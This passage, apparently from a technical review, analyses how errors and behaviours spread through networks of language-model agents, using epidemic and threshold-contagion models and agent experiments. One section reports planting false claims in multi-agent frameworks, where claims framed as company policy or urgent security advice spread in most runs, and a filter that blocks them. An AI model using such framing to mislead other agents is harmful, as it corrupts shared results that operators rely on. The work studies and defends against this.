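| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | For equal degrees, 16 to 24 links per agent |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | None |

At 16 links, the limit is q = 0.52. If agents adopt the claim more readily than that, changing the links cannot solve the problem, so the operator has to improve checking or accept lower accuracy.

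In simulations of the 32 agents, the chance that at least seven adopted the claim rose gradually as R passed 1, with no sudden jump, as expected in a group this small. With q = 1/3, it rose from 4.6% with 16 links per agent (R = 0.64) to 19.6% with 30 links per agent (R = 1.20). With q = 2/3, it rose from 26.6% to 58.4%.

The theorem applies only when every agent must be accurate by itself and every link works in both directions, so it rules out fewer networks than it might seem to. Suppose 31 agents send their answers to one agent that counts the votes and sends nothing back. That agent has more signals than it needs, and errors cannot circulate, so ρ is zero. The calculation also assumes that signals are independent, which is optimistic. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra link probably adds less accuracy than calculated, and the minimum number of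 links may be higher.

The grok-4.3 experiment described at the start fits the first step of the model exactly. With qt equal to a third, R was 0.67 on the ring and 1.33 and 1.67 on the two denser networks. The error also stopped spreading on the denser networks, because only one or two of the other agents could ever accept it. In a large random network with five links per agent and the same mix of agents, each adopter would have four onward links and pass the error to 1.33 more agents on average, so the error could keep spreading.

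The model always followed the displayed reliability figures, so the researchers in effect set the adoption rate themselves. The experiment therefore does not measure how often agents believe one another's ordinary mistakes.

### When each agent has a fixed message budget

The most serious objection to blaming dense networks comes from another theorem in the same paper. The argument so far assumes that each new link carries as many messages as the existing ones. Suppose instead that each agent holding the error can cause a total exposure of b, divided among its links. It then produces qb new adopters on average, however many links it has. So R = qb on every network in which each agent has someone to send to, and the threshold no longer depends on density.

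In the coordinator example, a ring agent with qt = 0.2 on each of its two links has a total of qb = 0.4. If every agent, including the coordinator, has that same total after the coordinator joins, each ring agent divides it among three links and the coordinator divides it among 100. The factor then stays at 0.4 instead of rising to 2.2.

Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009) had already found this result for diseases in *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*, along with a range of cases between the two extremes. In their model, each infected node contacts a set number of randomly chosen neighbours per step, and may contact the same one more than once. For the ring with a coordinator and an adoption probability of 0.2 per contacted agent, the factor is 0.2 with one contact per step and 0.84 with ten. It passes 1 at about 17 contacts and approaches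 2.2 as agents come closer to contacting all their neighbours. A coordinator is therefore dangerous in this model only if it can reach many agents in the time it takes to correct an error.

Network structure still has some effect under a fixed budget. In simulations by Niu and colleagues with R held at 1.2, the chance of a large outbreak varied between 16% and 28% as the number of links changed. The theorem also assumes that all agents are equally likely to adopt the error.

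Whether a real system's budget is close to fixed or grows with the number of readers depends on how its software delivers text. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues describe how six common frameworks route messages. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all agents read one shared conversation. In LangChain and MetaGPT, later roles read what earlier roles have written. In all four, the sender writes a message once however many agents read it, so each new reader adds exposure. LangGraph is closer to a fixed budget because its supervisor calls one worker at a time. In CrewAI, a manager instructs the workers and collects their answers, so the budget depends on how many workers each instruction reaches.

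Small teams thus mostly resemble the per-link case. Large platforms are harder to classify. A public post takes its author the same effort whether ten or ten thousand agents read it, but readers have limited attention. If each reader divides a fixed amount of it among the agents it follows, the threshold no longer depends on density, just as with a fixed sender budget. Large platforms probably fall somewhere in between, and an operator can check by measuring whether agents become less likely to act on each message as they receive more.

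### Errors that start at the hub or at the edge

Xie and colleagues measured how errors spread in the same six frameworks, using teams of three or four agents. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions and tracked which agents relied on it. When the error started at the first agent in the workflow, every agent had adopted it by the end in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% had in LangChain. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

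In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, the starting point made a large difference.

| Framework | Error starts at the coordinator | Error starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% of agents adopt it | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% of agents adopt it | 9.7% |

The worker figures are surprisingly low. One agent is 25% of a team of four, so unless the count excludes the starting agent, in many runs even that worker never relied on the error. If so, part of the gap may come from how seldom the system uses a worker's output, as well as how seldom other agents believe it.

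*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* points to a benefit of the same pattern. True information was more likely to persist and spread when the prominent agents were also reliable. A hub amplifies whatever it accepts, so its accuracy matters more than any other agent's.

The wording of a claim and the details of routing can matter as much as topology. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as messages and checked whether they affected the final result. Plainly worded claims usually failed. Those presented as company policy or urgent security advice succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, but in only 32% to 52% in CrewAI. LangGraph, which has the same star pattern as CrewAI, was close to 100%. Messages designed to make agents pass them on are an extreme case, and the same threshold applies to them.

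Xie and colleagues also fitted a spreading model to their data. In the model, each agent holding the error persuades each reader with probability β per round and drops the error with probability δ per round, so the error grows at first if βρ > δ. The ratio β/δ is the qt used above. The model fit the observed curves closely, but this is weak evidence for a threshold because δ was almost zero in most of the fits. If agents hardly ever correct themselves, nearly any network with loops is above the threshold.

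The condition can also be misleading for a team without loops. A chain in which each agent writes once has a spectral radius of zero because no message returns to an earlier agent, yet errors in such chains reached most or all of the agents. The threshold describes whether an error can keep multiplying over many rounds, not whether it will pass from the first agent to the last in a short chain.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a better method for these short workflows in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They measure how much each agent enlarges or reduces an error in its input, multiply these effects along every path to the final answer, and add up the paths. They treat discussions with a fixed number of rounds the same way, counting each turn as a separate step. They used the method to rank different setups by how strongly they would respond to errors. Across three models and six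 workflows, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the response directly. The method measures changes in the text of the final output, which may not make the answer wrong.

Even where loops exist, a reported spectral radius needs checking before anyone treats it as a warning. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which models how preferences pass between agents that evaluate work, sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so any positive influence between the agents pushes the spectral radius above 1, as the paper acknowledges. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) separates two easily confused quantities: the spectral radius, which indicates whether false claims grow over time, and a reproduction number, which estimates how many further false contributions one claim produces.

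To contain errors without changing the links between agents, Xie and colleagues built a filter that sits between them. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back to the sender for correction and can look up uncertain claims in an outside source. The fastest version skips this lookup, the balanced version uses it only for claims from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strict version uses it for all uncertain claims.

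| Method | Final results that were usable and free of the error | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast filter | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced filter | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict filter | 93% | 57,610 |

Detecting false claims did little unless the system also blocked them. When the researchers left detection on but removed blocking, only 3% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2% without any protection.

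In LangGraph, the fast filter cut β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the error at the end fell from 80% to 18%. In AutoGen, β fell from 0.26 to 0.05 and the share from 76% to 17%. But the fitted δ was zero in both filtered systems, so βρ was still greater than δ. By the researchers' condition, the filter slowed the error without bringing it below the threshold, and the tasks ended before it could spread further. Agents that run for weeks would give the error more time to spread, so they would also need a way to remove errors that get past the filter.

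## When agents act only after enough of their contacts have

Some decisions follow threshold contagion, in which an agent changes its behaviour only after enough of its contacts have changed theirs. For example, an agent might switch to a new data format only once a fifth of the agents it works with use it. This differs from simple contagion, where one message can be enough.

In a classic example from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. That number is the person's threshold, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but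 nobody would join them. An observer who saw only the outcomes would probably conclude that the two crowds were very different, although only one person's threshold had changed.

Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If a share r is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is F(r), and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation of the thresholds increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes about 12.2. The jump occurs because F(r) = r no longer has a solution at a low value of r.

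Chance differences between groups can have the same effect. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random from a large population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. Granovetter calculated that about half of these crowds would produce one rioter or none, because they lack someone with a threshold of 0% or 1%. Similarly, two teams of agents drawn from the same population could behave in opposite ways.

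Everyone in these crowds sees everyone else. When Granovetter's simulations gave friends more influence than strangers, the crowd that had produced 100 rioters most often produced only one rioter. The outcome therefore depends on who influences whom as well as on the thresholds.

### The cascade window

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave each agent a limited set of contacts. An agent acts once at least a fraction φ of its contacts have acted, and then stays active. Suppose one agent in a large random network starts out active. Short loops are rare, so each of that agent's neighbours has only one active contact at first. A neighbour with k contacts acts if 1/k is at least φ, and Watts calls such agents vulnerable. With φ = 0.18, agents with up to five contacts are vulnerable, while an agent with six needs two of them to be active.

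A single agent can set off a large cascade only if the vulnerable agents form a giant component of their own. The condition for this resembles the Molloy-Reed condition, but counts only vulnerable agents. Let p_k be the share of agents with k links and c the mean degree. A randomly chosen link leads to an agent with k links with probability kp_k/c. If that agent is vulnerable, it acts and exposes k − 1 others. Otherwise the spread stops there. A large cascade is therefore possible when

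Σ k(k − 1)p_k / c > 1,

where the sum runs over the vulnerable agents' degrees.

In a random network, an agent reached along a link has j further links with probability e^(−c)c^j/j!. At φ = 0.18 it is vulnerable if j is at most four. Multiplying each probability by j and adding them up gives the average number of onward links through vulnerable agents, so the condition becomes

c·e^(−c)·(1 + c + c²/2 + c³/6) > 1.

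The left-hand side is 1.11 at a mean degree of 5.5 and 0.91 at 6. It exceeds 1 only for mean degrees between about 1.02 and 5.76, which Watts calls the cascade window. The table gives the results for a very large network in which one random agent starts active.

| Mean degree | Onward links through vulnerable agents | Chance of a large cascade | Share of agents it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0% | – |
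| 1.1 | 1.07 | 14% | 15% |
| 3 | 1.94 | 87% | 94% |
| 5.5 | 1.11 | 38% | Over 99% |
| 5.75 | 1.01 | 3% | Over 99% |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0% | – |

Raising the mean degree of a network of 100,000 agents from 5.5 to 6 adds 25,000 links to the existing 275,000. In simple contagion, where an error has a fixed chance of passing along each link, the extra links would help it spread. Under the threshold rule, they stop the cascade because each active contact is a smaller fraction of an agent's contacts. The share of vulnerable agents falls only from 53% to 45%, but the remaining vulnerable agents no longer form a giant component.

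### Rare but nearly total cascades

Near the lower edge of the window, almost all agents are vulnerable, and the scarcity of links limits cascades. The transition there is continuous, like the appearance of the giant component, and a cascade just past the edge reaches only a small part of the network.

Near the upper edge, agents have many links, but most do not act when only one contact has. Most starting agents therefore set off few or no others. Occasionally, one is linked to the giant component of vulnerable agents, which holds only about 15% of all agents at a mean degree of 5.5. Once its agents have acted, many agents with six to eleven links have the two active contacts they need. These agents then help trigger others that need three, and the cascade reaches nearly the whole network.

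As the mean degree approaches 5.76, the chance of such a cascade falls smoothly to zero while its size stays close to 100%. Above 5.76, a single agent no longer sets off a large cascade, so the size drops discontinuously. Large cascades are therefore difficult to detect by testing just below this point. At a mean degree of 5.75, an operator who planted 20 separate errors, each in a random agent, would see no large cascade 57% of the time.

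Even at a mean degree of 6, where the window is closed, a large cascade can happen if several agents start out active, because some others will have two active contacts by chance. By an extension of the calculation to this case, about 17 active agents per 100,000, placed at random, are enough to start a nearly total cascade. At a mean degree of 8, it takes about 600 per 100,000. In small networks, even one active agent is occasionally enough. Watts saw one total cascade in 1,000 trials on a network of 1,000 agents with a mean degree of 6.14.

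Hubs have a mixed effect. Watts found that heavy-tailed networks are less exposed to random shocks than random networks with the same mean degree, because their vulnerable agents have few links for spreading a change. Varied thresholds widen the range of conditions in which cascades can occur, since some agents, such as a coordinator that acts on a single report, can then be both easily influenced and well connected.

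The upper edge exists only because the threshold is a fraction of an agent's contacts, which means inactive contacts count against acting. If each agent needs a fixed number of active contacts, such as two independent confirmations, extra links can only make it easier for the agent to act. An operator needs to know which rule the agents follow before relying on extra links for protection. Language-model agents may follow neither rule exactly, as the next section explains.

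### Why shortcuts can stop a cascade

Threshold contagion can also spread where no agent is vulnerable, if neighbouring agents share contacts. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, illustrate this with a ring in which each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side and acts after two of its contacts have. If two adjacent agents are active, the next agent along is linked to both, so it acts. The agent after that then has two active contacts and acts too, and so on around the ring.

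When agents act only after two of their contacts have, a single shortcut from the active stretch can't activate a distant agent, because it provides only one active contact. Starting the behaviour there takes three parallel links. Two activate one agent, and the third link and that agent together activate its neighbour. A threshold of *a* contacts requires *a*(*a* + 1)/2 parallel links, so a threshold of three requires six.

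Randomly moved links rarely land in this pattern, and moving them can break the chain along which the behaviour was spreading. In the ring with four links per agent, neighbouring groups share exactly three links, all of which are needed for the behaviour to spread. With ten links per agent, they share 15, so some can move without breaking the chain.

Centola and Macy then simulated 40,000 agents on a square grid, each with eight neighbours, and moved a growing share of the links to random places while keeping each agent's number of links fixed. With a threshold of two contacts, the behaviour reached nearly all agents until about 10% of the links were random, and beyond that it almost always failed to spread. With a threshold of three, the limit was about 3%. In every run, the behaviour reached either at least 99% of agents or less than 1%. In a clustered network with hubs, moving 0.1% of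 the links was enough to stop most cascades, although the decline was more gradual. Many agents in that network had fewer than five links, so there were few redundant links between their neighbourhoods.

Below these limits, a moderate number of shortcuts made the behaviour spread faster on the grid, because some of them happened to form usable parallel links. The range of shortcut numbers that had this effect narrowed as the threshold rose. When each agent had 48 neighbours, the range disappeared for thresholds above 16.

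In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment, a borderline claim spread less widely once rewiring had removed most of the clustering. That result fits this account, but it does not prove that the agents had thresholds, because repeated messages from the same cluster can also help simple contagion when each message has only a small chance of success.

### An experiment with people

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested the prediction on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each participant had a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies" and received an email whenever one of them registered for a health forum. The forum was accessible only through the study, so participants could not hear about it elsewhere.

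Centola built six pairs of networks. Each pair had a clustered lattice and a random network, with the same number of people and buddies per person in both. One pair had 98 people per network and three pairs had 128, and each person in these four pairs had six buddies. The other two pairs had 144 people per network and eight buddies per person. Each trial ran for three weeks and began with one randomly chosen node sending invitations.

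On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after the first, and a third email added a smaller increase. Those who registered after more emails were also more likely to return to the forum. Fewer than 15% came back after registering on one email, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

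The experiment is strong evidence that the arrangement of links mattered, because people were assigned to networks at random and had the same number of contacts in both networks of each pair. It is weaker evidence for a strict threshold. Many people registered after a single email, and more than a third of those in the random networks registered even though they seldom had buddies in common. Registering was also easy, and Centola expected more demanding behaviours to need more reinforcement and so depend more on clustering.

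### When one contact is sometimes enough

The case against shortcuts is much weaker if agents occasionally act after only one contact has. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, studied the same ring with four links per agent and a threshold of two. If no agent acts below the threshold, the behaviour takes n/2 steps to reach all n agents. Eckles and colleagues kept the links between immediate neighbours, replaced the others with random links, and let an agent with one active immediate neighbour act with a small probability q at each step.

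The time to reach everyone then grows roughly as √n/q. In a large network, shortcuts therefore speed up the spread once q is well above 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 agents and 0.1% for a million. The behaviour first spreads along the ring until the active stretch is long enough that two of its random links are likely to lead to the same distant agent, which starts a new stretch there. Moving only a few links still slows the spread in this model, because two of them rarely lead to the same agent.

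Eckles and colleagues found the same benefit in simulations on real social networks, including 175 Chinese villages and 40 Facebook college networks. Agents always acted once two of their contacts had, and had a 5% chance of acting at each step when only one had. Moving 10% of the links to random places shortened the average time to reach 90% of agents in all five collections of networks. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more links at random helped more than adding 25% more links between people with contacts in common.

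These results concern only how fast the behaviour spreads, because agents in the main model never switch back and the behaviour eventually reaches everyone in a connected network, with or without shortcuts. Centola and Macy had also tried probabilistic thresholds, but their agents could switch off again, and random links still slowed the spread and finally stopped it. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how often one contact is enough to activate an agent and how long the agent stays active.

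Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, varied both. In their model, each exposure succeeds with probability p₁ until an agent has met a set number of active contacts, and with a higher probability p₂ after that. Each adopter influences its neighbours for T steps. On a random network where everyone has k links, the behaviour spreads widely once p₁ exceeds

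1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T).

The threshold is the same as for simple contagion: each adopter passes the behaviour to one further agent on average through single contacts alone. With six links per agent, this happens when the chance of adopting from a single contact is 20% per step if adopters are influential for one step, or about 4% if they are influential for five. Reinforcement is then no longer necessary for the behaviour to spread, although it may still help.

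Clustered networks did better when p₁ was close to zero and p₂ was high. Even under the settings most favourable to them, they reached at least 5% more of the population in at most 22% of the combinations where p₂ was at least as large as p₁. They had this advantage only when p₂ was nearly twice p₁ or more. Wan and colleagues say studies of human influence rarely find such a ratio. They attribute Centola's experimental result to conditions that favour clustering, namely few links per person and invitations that probably lost their influence quickly.

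For an agent population, it therefore matters whether messages remain visible. An announcement that stays in a shared conversation gives each reader many chances to act on it, which favours random links. Clustering has more of an advantage when announcements soon drop out of view. The 22% figure treats every pair of values as equally likely, so it is not the probability that a real population falls in that region. Software can also impose strict rules that would be unusual among people, such as requiring two approvals before an action.

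### How sharp the boundary is when agents can change back

Agents may also drop a behaviour and take it up again later. *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks* (Beji, Arfaoui and BenMiled, 2026) simulates this with 50,000 nodes that have an average of 100 contacts each. One percent of nodes start out active. At each step, every active node sends a signal to each of its inactive contacts, and each signal arrives with probability β. A node becomes active only if signals from at least a fraction θ of its contacts arrive in the same step, and it switches off after a fixed time.

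In over 180,000 trials, the behaviour either died out or persisted to the end of the run. Raising θ by only 0.005 to 0.008 was typically enough to move the chance of dying out from 10% to 90%. For a node with 100 contacts, that is less than one extra contact. The highest threshold at which the behaviour could persist rose by about 60% when β was raised from 0.3 to 0.8, but by only 15% to 25% when nodes stayed active three times as long.

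Topology made a smaller difference. A heavy-tailed network sustained the behaviour at thresholds 0.003 to 0.005 higher than a random network did, and its transition was less sharp. Beji and colleagues suggest that active hubs help by signalling to many neighbours at once. This is compatible with Watts's finding that heavy-tailed networks are less exposed, because Watts started with a single active agent and Beji and colleagues started with 500.

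The narrow boundary does not prove that the transition is discontinuous, because survival is a yes-or-no outcome and the simulations used only one network of each type, both of the same size. The boundary's position depends on the seed fraction, which was 1% throughout. Beji and colleagues leave testing other seed fractions and checking for hysteresis to future work.

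## How language-model agents respond to their contacts

Researchers can test whether language-model agents act once a certain fraction of their contacts have acted, once a fixed number have, or by neither rule. They can do this by measuring the response function f(m, k), the probability that an agent acts when m of its k contacts have. The rules in earlier sections are special cases. In simple contagion, each new exposure has the same chance of success, so f is the same for every m above zero. Under Watts's rule, f jumps from 0 to 1 once m/k reaches the threshold φ. If agents need two confirmations, f jumps from 0 to 1 at m = 2, whatever the value of k.

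Researchers usually have to infer this function from observed behaviour when they study people. A language model can answer the same prompt hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can describe a situation to it and count the answers.

### A measurement with four political posts

Baumann and Starnini tested how mistral:7b, a small open-weight model, responds to its contacts' views. The prompt described a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, showed a post, and stated that m of the user's k contacts supported it. The model answered yes or no to sharing the post. Two posts called for limiting or stopping migration, one for defunding the police, and one for a universal right to own a gun. They ran the prompt 200 times for each combination of post, m and k, with k up to 155.

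When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the model shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The agents therefore don't start sharing at a fixed fraction of contacts, and they don't start at a fixed number either. The table shows roughly how many contacts must have shared a post before an agent is more likely than not to share it, with ranges covering the four posts.

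| Contacts | Fraction needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

A post's content matters most when an agent has few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts shared the post, the model shared the gun-rights post 82% of the time, the police post 23%, the post on limiting migration 20%, and the post on stopping migration 2%.

Baumann and Starnini then ran full simulations with 1,000 agents, querying the model for every decision. They used random networks with mean degrees of 2 and 5, and a heavy-tailed network with a mean degree of about 6. A randomly chosen fraction of agents started by sharing the post. Each of the remaining agents made a new decision whenever another of its contacts shared the post, and no agent could undo a share.

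### From one agent's answers to a tipping point

An agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share, and it stays out only if it declines every time. The probability that it has shared by then is therefore

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

For example, an agent that shares 20% of the time after one contact and 50% of the time after a second has a 60% chance of sharing at least once over the two contacts.

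The next step uses mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular neighbours by average ones. Let s be the seed fraction and u the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared by the end. That agent either started out sharing or was persuaded by its other contacts, so

u = s + (1 − s)·A(u),

where A(u) is the average chance of persuasion. For an agent with k contacts, the calculation takes each possible number m of sharing agents among the other k − 1 contacts, multiplies its probability by F(m, k), and adds up the results. It then averages over degrees, giving each degree a weight proportional to the number of links that lead to it. Starting with u = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result gives the smallest solution, which is where the cascade stops. A similar sum over all k contacts gives the final share of agents.

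In an invented network, every agent has four contacts. F is 10% with one sharing contact, 90% with two, and 100% with three or four. An agent reached along a link has three other contacts, so

A(u) = 0.1·3u(1 − u)² + 0.9·3u²(1 − u) + u³.

With a seed fraction of 5%, the cascade ends at 11% of agents. With 7.5% it ends at 24%, and with 8% at 31%. At 8.1% the low solution no longer exists, and the cascade reaches everyone.

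The table gives the seed fractions at which the same calculation, using the measured responses, predicts that a post will reach half of all agents.

| Post | Random, mean degree 2 | Random, mean degree 5 | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun rights | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Stop migration | Not reached by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

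On the two denser networks, the predicted cascade jumps in size at these values. On the sparsest network, only the gun-rights post's cascade jumps, and the others grow smoothly. Raising the mean degree from 2 to 5 makes the gun-rights post harder to spread and the other three easier.

The full simulations came close to these predictions. On the random network with mean degree 5, the tipping points ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% across the posts. On the heavy-tailed network they ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, slightly above the predictions. Baumann and Starnini attribute the deviations near the tipping points to the limited size of the networks.

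This agreement is less surprising because the simulated agents were given only the post, m and k, and the researchers had measured the response to exactly that information. The result shows that the network theory works with realistic, gradual responses, but not that agents with more information are equally predictable.

### Why an average response gives the wrong forecast

Measuring the response at every degree takes many queries, and using one curve for all agents would take fewer. To test this simplification, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured curves over all the degrees in each network, which gave a curve that depends only on the fraction of contacts that have shared.

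The averaged curve predicted sharing of the gun-rights post badly on the sparsest network, where 72% of links lead to agents with two to four contacts. An agent with two contacts always shared this post after one of them had, and an agent with three did so 82% of the time. Each new sharer therefore led an average of 0.79 further agents to share when it was their only sharing contact, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. This is the quantity in Watts's cascade condition, calculated with measured probabilities instead of strict thresholds. Because it was close to 1, seeding 1.6% of agents was enough for sharing to jump to about 73%. The averaged curve puts the probability of sharing at only 45% for an agent with one sharing contact out of three, so it misses the jump and underestimates the final share by up to 50 percentage points.

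In most other cases, the averaged curve overestimates how easily posts spread. In the heavy-tailed network, only 11% of agents have ten or more contacts, but they account for 94% of the distinct degree values. The average therefore resembles the response of a hub, which shares a post when only a small fraction of its contacts have shared it. The averaged curve puts the tipping point at a seed fraction of 1% or less, while the correct values are between 4% and 13%.

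Much of this error comes from counting each degree once, however rare it is. When the researchers weighted each degree by how many links lead to it, the average error in the final share across the twelve combinations of post and network fell from 14 to 7.6 percentage points. On the heavy-tailed network, the error for the post about stopping migration fell from 36 to 4 points. But no weighting removed the error in every combination, and for the gun-rights post on the same network it stayed at about 15 points.

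Applying the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent usually produced even larger errors. When the researchers matched agents by the fraction of contacts sharing, every post spread widely on every network from a seed fraction of 0.5%, but when they matched them by the number sharing, the posts hardly spread. The direction of the error also depends on the post, so an operator can't fix it with a standard correction for the network.

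### Why small errors grow near the tipping point

Even a response measured at the right degree has some error, and the effect of that error depends on how close the population is to tipping. Suppose the chance of sharing with one sharing contact in the invented four-contact network is really 12% instead of 10%. With a seed fraction of 3%, the final share rises only from 5.8% to 6.6%. With a seed fraction of 7.5%, it rises from 24% to 100%, because the tipping point falls from about 8% to 7.1%.

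The difference comes from feedback. If each extra sharer leads to r further sharers on average, the total effect of one extra sharer is 1/(1 − r), as with an error reproduction factor below 1. In the example, r is about 0.48 at a seed fraction of 3%, so the network roughly doubles a small error. At 7.5%, r is 0.86 and the error grows sevenfold. At the tipping point, r reaches 1 and the effect has no limit.

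An estimate of 10% from 200 queries has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is as large as the difference in this example. An operator predicting whether a population will tip therefore needs the most precise measurements when the population is near its tipping point.

Baumann and Starnini tested one small model with one prompt, and only on decisions to share a post. They did not check whether rewording the gun-rights post would change its unusual result. The agents had no memory, and the formula for F depends on this because it treats repeated decisions as independent. The theory is also less accurate on clustered networks, where an agent's contacts influence one another.

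### When every agent sees the whole group

In a complete network, all agents have the same number of contacts, so one response curve is enough for a group of a given size. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured such curves for ten models in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025; journal version 2026). They used the same procedure as the conformity experiment in the first section, but the agents chose between two meaningless labels, such as "k" and "z". They swapped the labels' roles at random, which cancelled any slight preference for one of them.

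The choices of nine of the ten models approximately followed the tanh formula from that section, without the leaning h. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes went against small majorities. In the formula, β is how strongly agents follow the majority, and the researchers call it the majority force.

A group can reach full agreement quickly only if β is above about ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents. Near full agreement, each agent still picks the minority label with a probability of about e^(−2β), so about Ne^(−2β) agents disagree at any time. That number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N. This threshold is about 1.7 for 30 agents, 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000.

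The required β rises with group size, while the measured β of most models eventually falls. The critical group size is the size at which the two are equal. In larger groups, the time to reach full agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents.

| Model | Version | Critical group size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | About 1,000 |
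| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

These models are more than two years old, so the numbers are a poor guide to the limits of current models. Among them, models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had larger critical sizes. Newer models may therefore agree in much larger groups, but that is an extrapolation.

Most agents in a group can still agree when the group exceeds the critical size. With β = 2, a group of 1,000 settles with about 98% of agents on one side, although it is far from meeting the requirement for full agreement. The critical size is therefore a poor guide to whether a group can shift as a whole.

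Baumann and Starnini describe their results as consistent with these. Both studies find that the number of contacts matters, but in different ways. In the label experiment, agents follow a given majority less reliably as the group grows, whereas in the sharing experiment, agents with more contacts act in response to a smaller fraction of them. The label experiment could not have detected the second effect, because its two options were interchangeable and the switching point was always an even split.

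Real options are rarely interchangeable. In their later study of conformity, De Marzo and colleagues included the leaning h and used the fitted curves to forecast which groups could remain stuck on an opinion they would not otherwise choose. This is possible when β is above 1 and h, ignoring its sign, is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β).

This gives the value of 0.138 from the first section at β = 1.5, and about 0.27 at β = 2. So groups that follow the majority more strongly can get stuck even with a stronger leaning the other way.

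The researchers tested this with nine models and 20 pairs of opinions per model. For each pair, they started ten groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion the model leaned against. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups kept that opinion from the pairs where they shifted back toward the one the model favoured. Of about 100 pairs tested with Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% fell in the range where groups can get stuck, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 Mini.

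### Agents that exchange arguments

The agents described so far saw only counts or lists of opinions. El and colleagues studied groups of 32 agents that also wrote to one another. Each agent had its own persona and responded to either a two-option maths problem or a political statement. In each of eight rounds, it read its contacts' latest messages, gave its opinion, and wrote a short message with a reason. Links were friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt listed messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts separately.

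The main data cover 9,600 groups built on GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fitted a formula based on the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours. Write the two opinions as +1 and −1. Let X be the sum of an agent's friendly contacts' opinions and Y the sum of its unfriendly contacts' opinions. The chance that the agent's next opinion is +1 is then

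P = 1/(1 + e^(−(aX + bY + g))).

The weights a and b measure how strongly the two kinds of contact pull on the agent, and g is its own leaning, estimated from the text of its persona and the question. The fitted a was between 0.99 and 3.03. The fitted b was at most 0.73 and usually positive, so most agents moved slightly towards even their unfriendly contacts. El and colleagues use the lack of strong repulsion to explain why the groups tended towards consensus instead of splitting into two camps.

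The formula's score is its average accuracy on four kinds of case, in which an agent kept +1, kept −1, changed to +1 or changed to −1. A rule that always copies the current opinion scores 50% for the next round. On held-out questions, the formula scored 75% to 86% across the four models. When it had to predict all eight rounds from the initial opinions, it scored 61% to 77%.

The researchers fitted the formula on random networks and then tested it with GPT-4o-mini on other kinds, including low-rank networks, in which a few underlying factors determine the links.

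| Network | Next round, political | Next round, maths | All rounds, political | All rounds, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random networks | 86% | 85% | 77% | 66% |
| Low-rank | 95% | 98% | 89% | 81% |
| Square grid | 93% | 95% | 84% | 71% |
| Triangular grid | 85% | 88% | 73% | 60% |

It also worked on mixed groups of 64 agents, half GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It scored 80% to 82% for the next round and 67% to 70% for all rounds.

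Knowing which agents were linked improved predictions much more for some models than for others. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, a version of the formula that used only the group's average opinion scored 57% over all rounds on new random networks, 20 points below the full formula. For Gemma on maths problems, both versions scored about 68% over all rounds, although the full formula was eight points better at predicting the next round.

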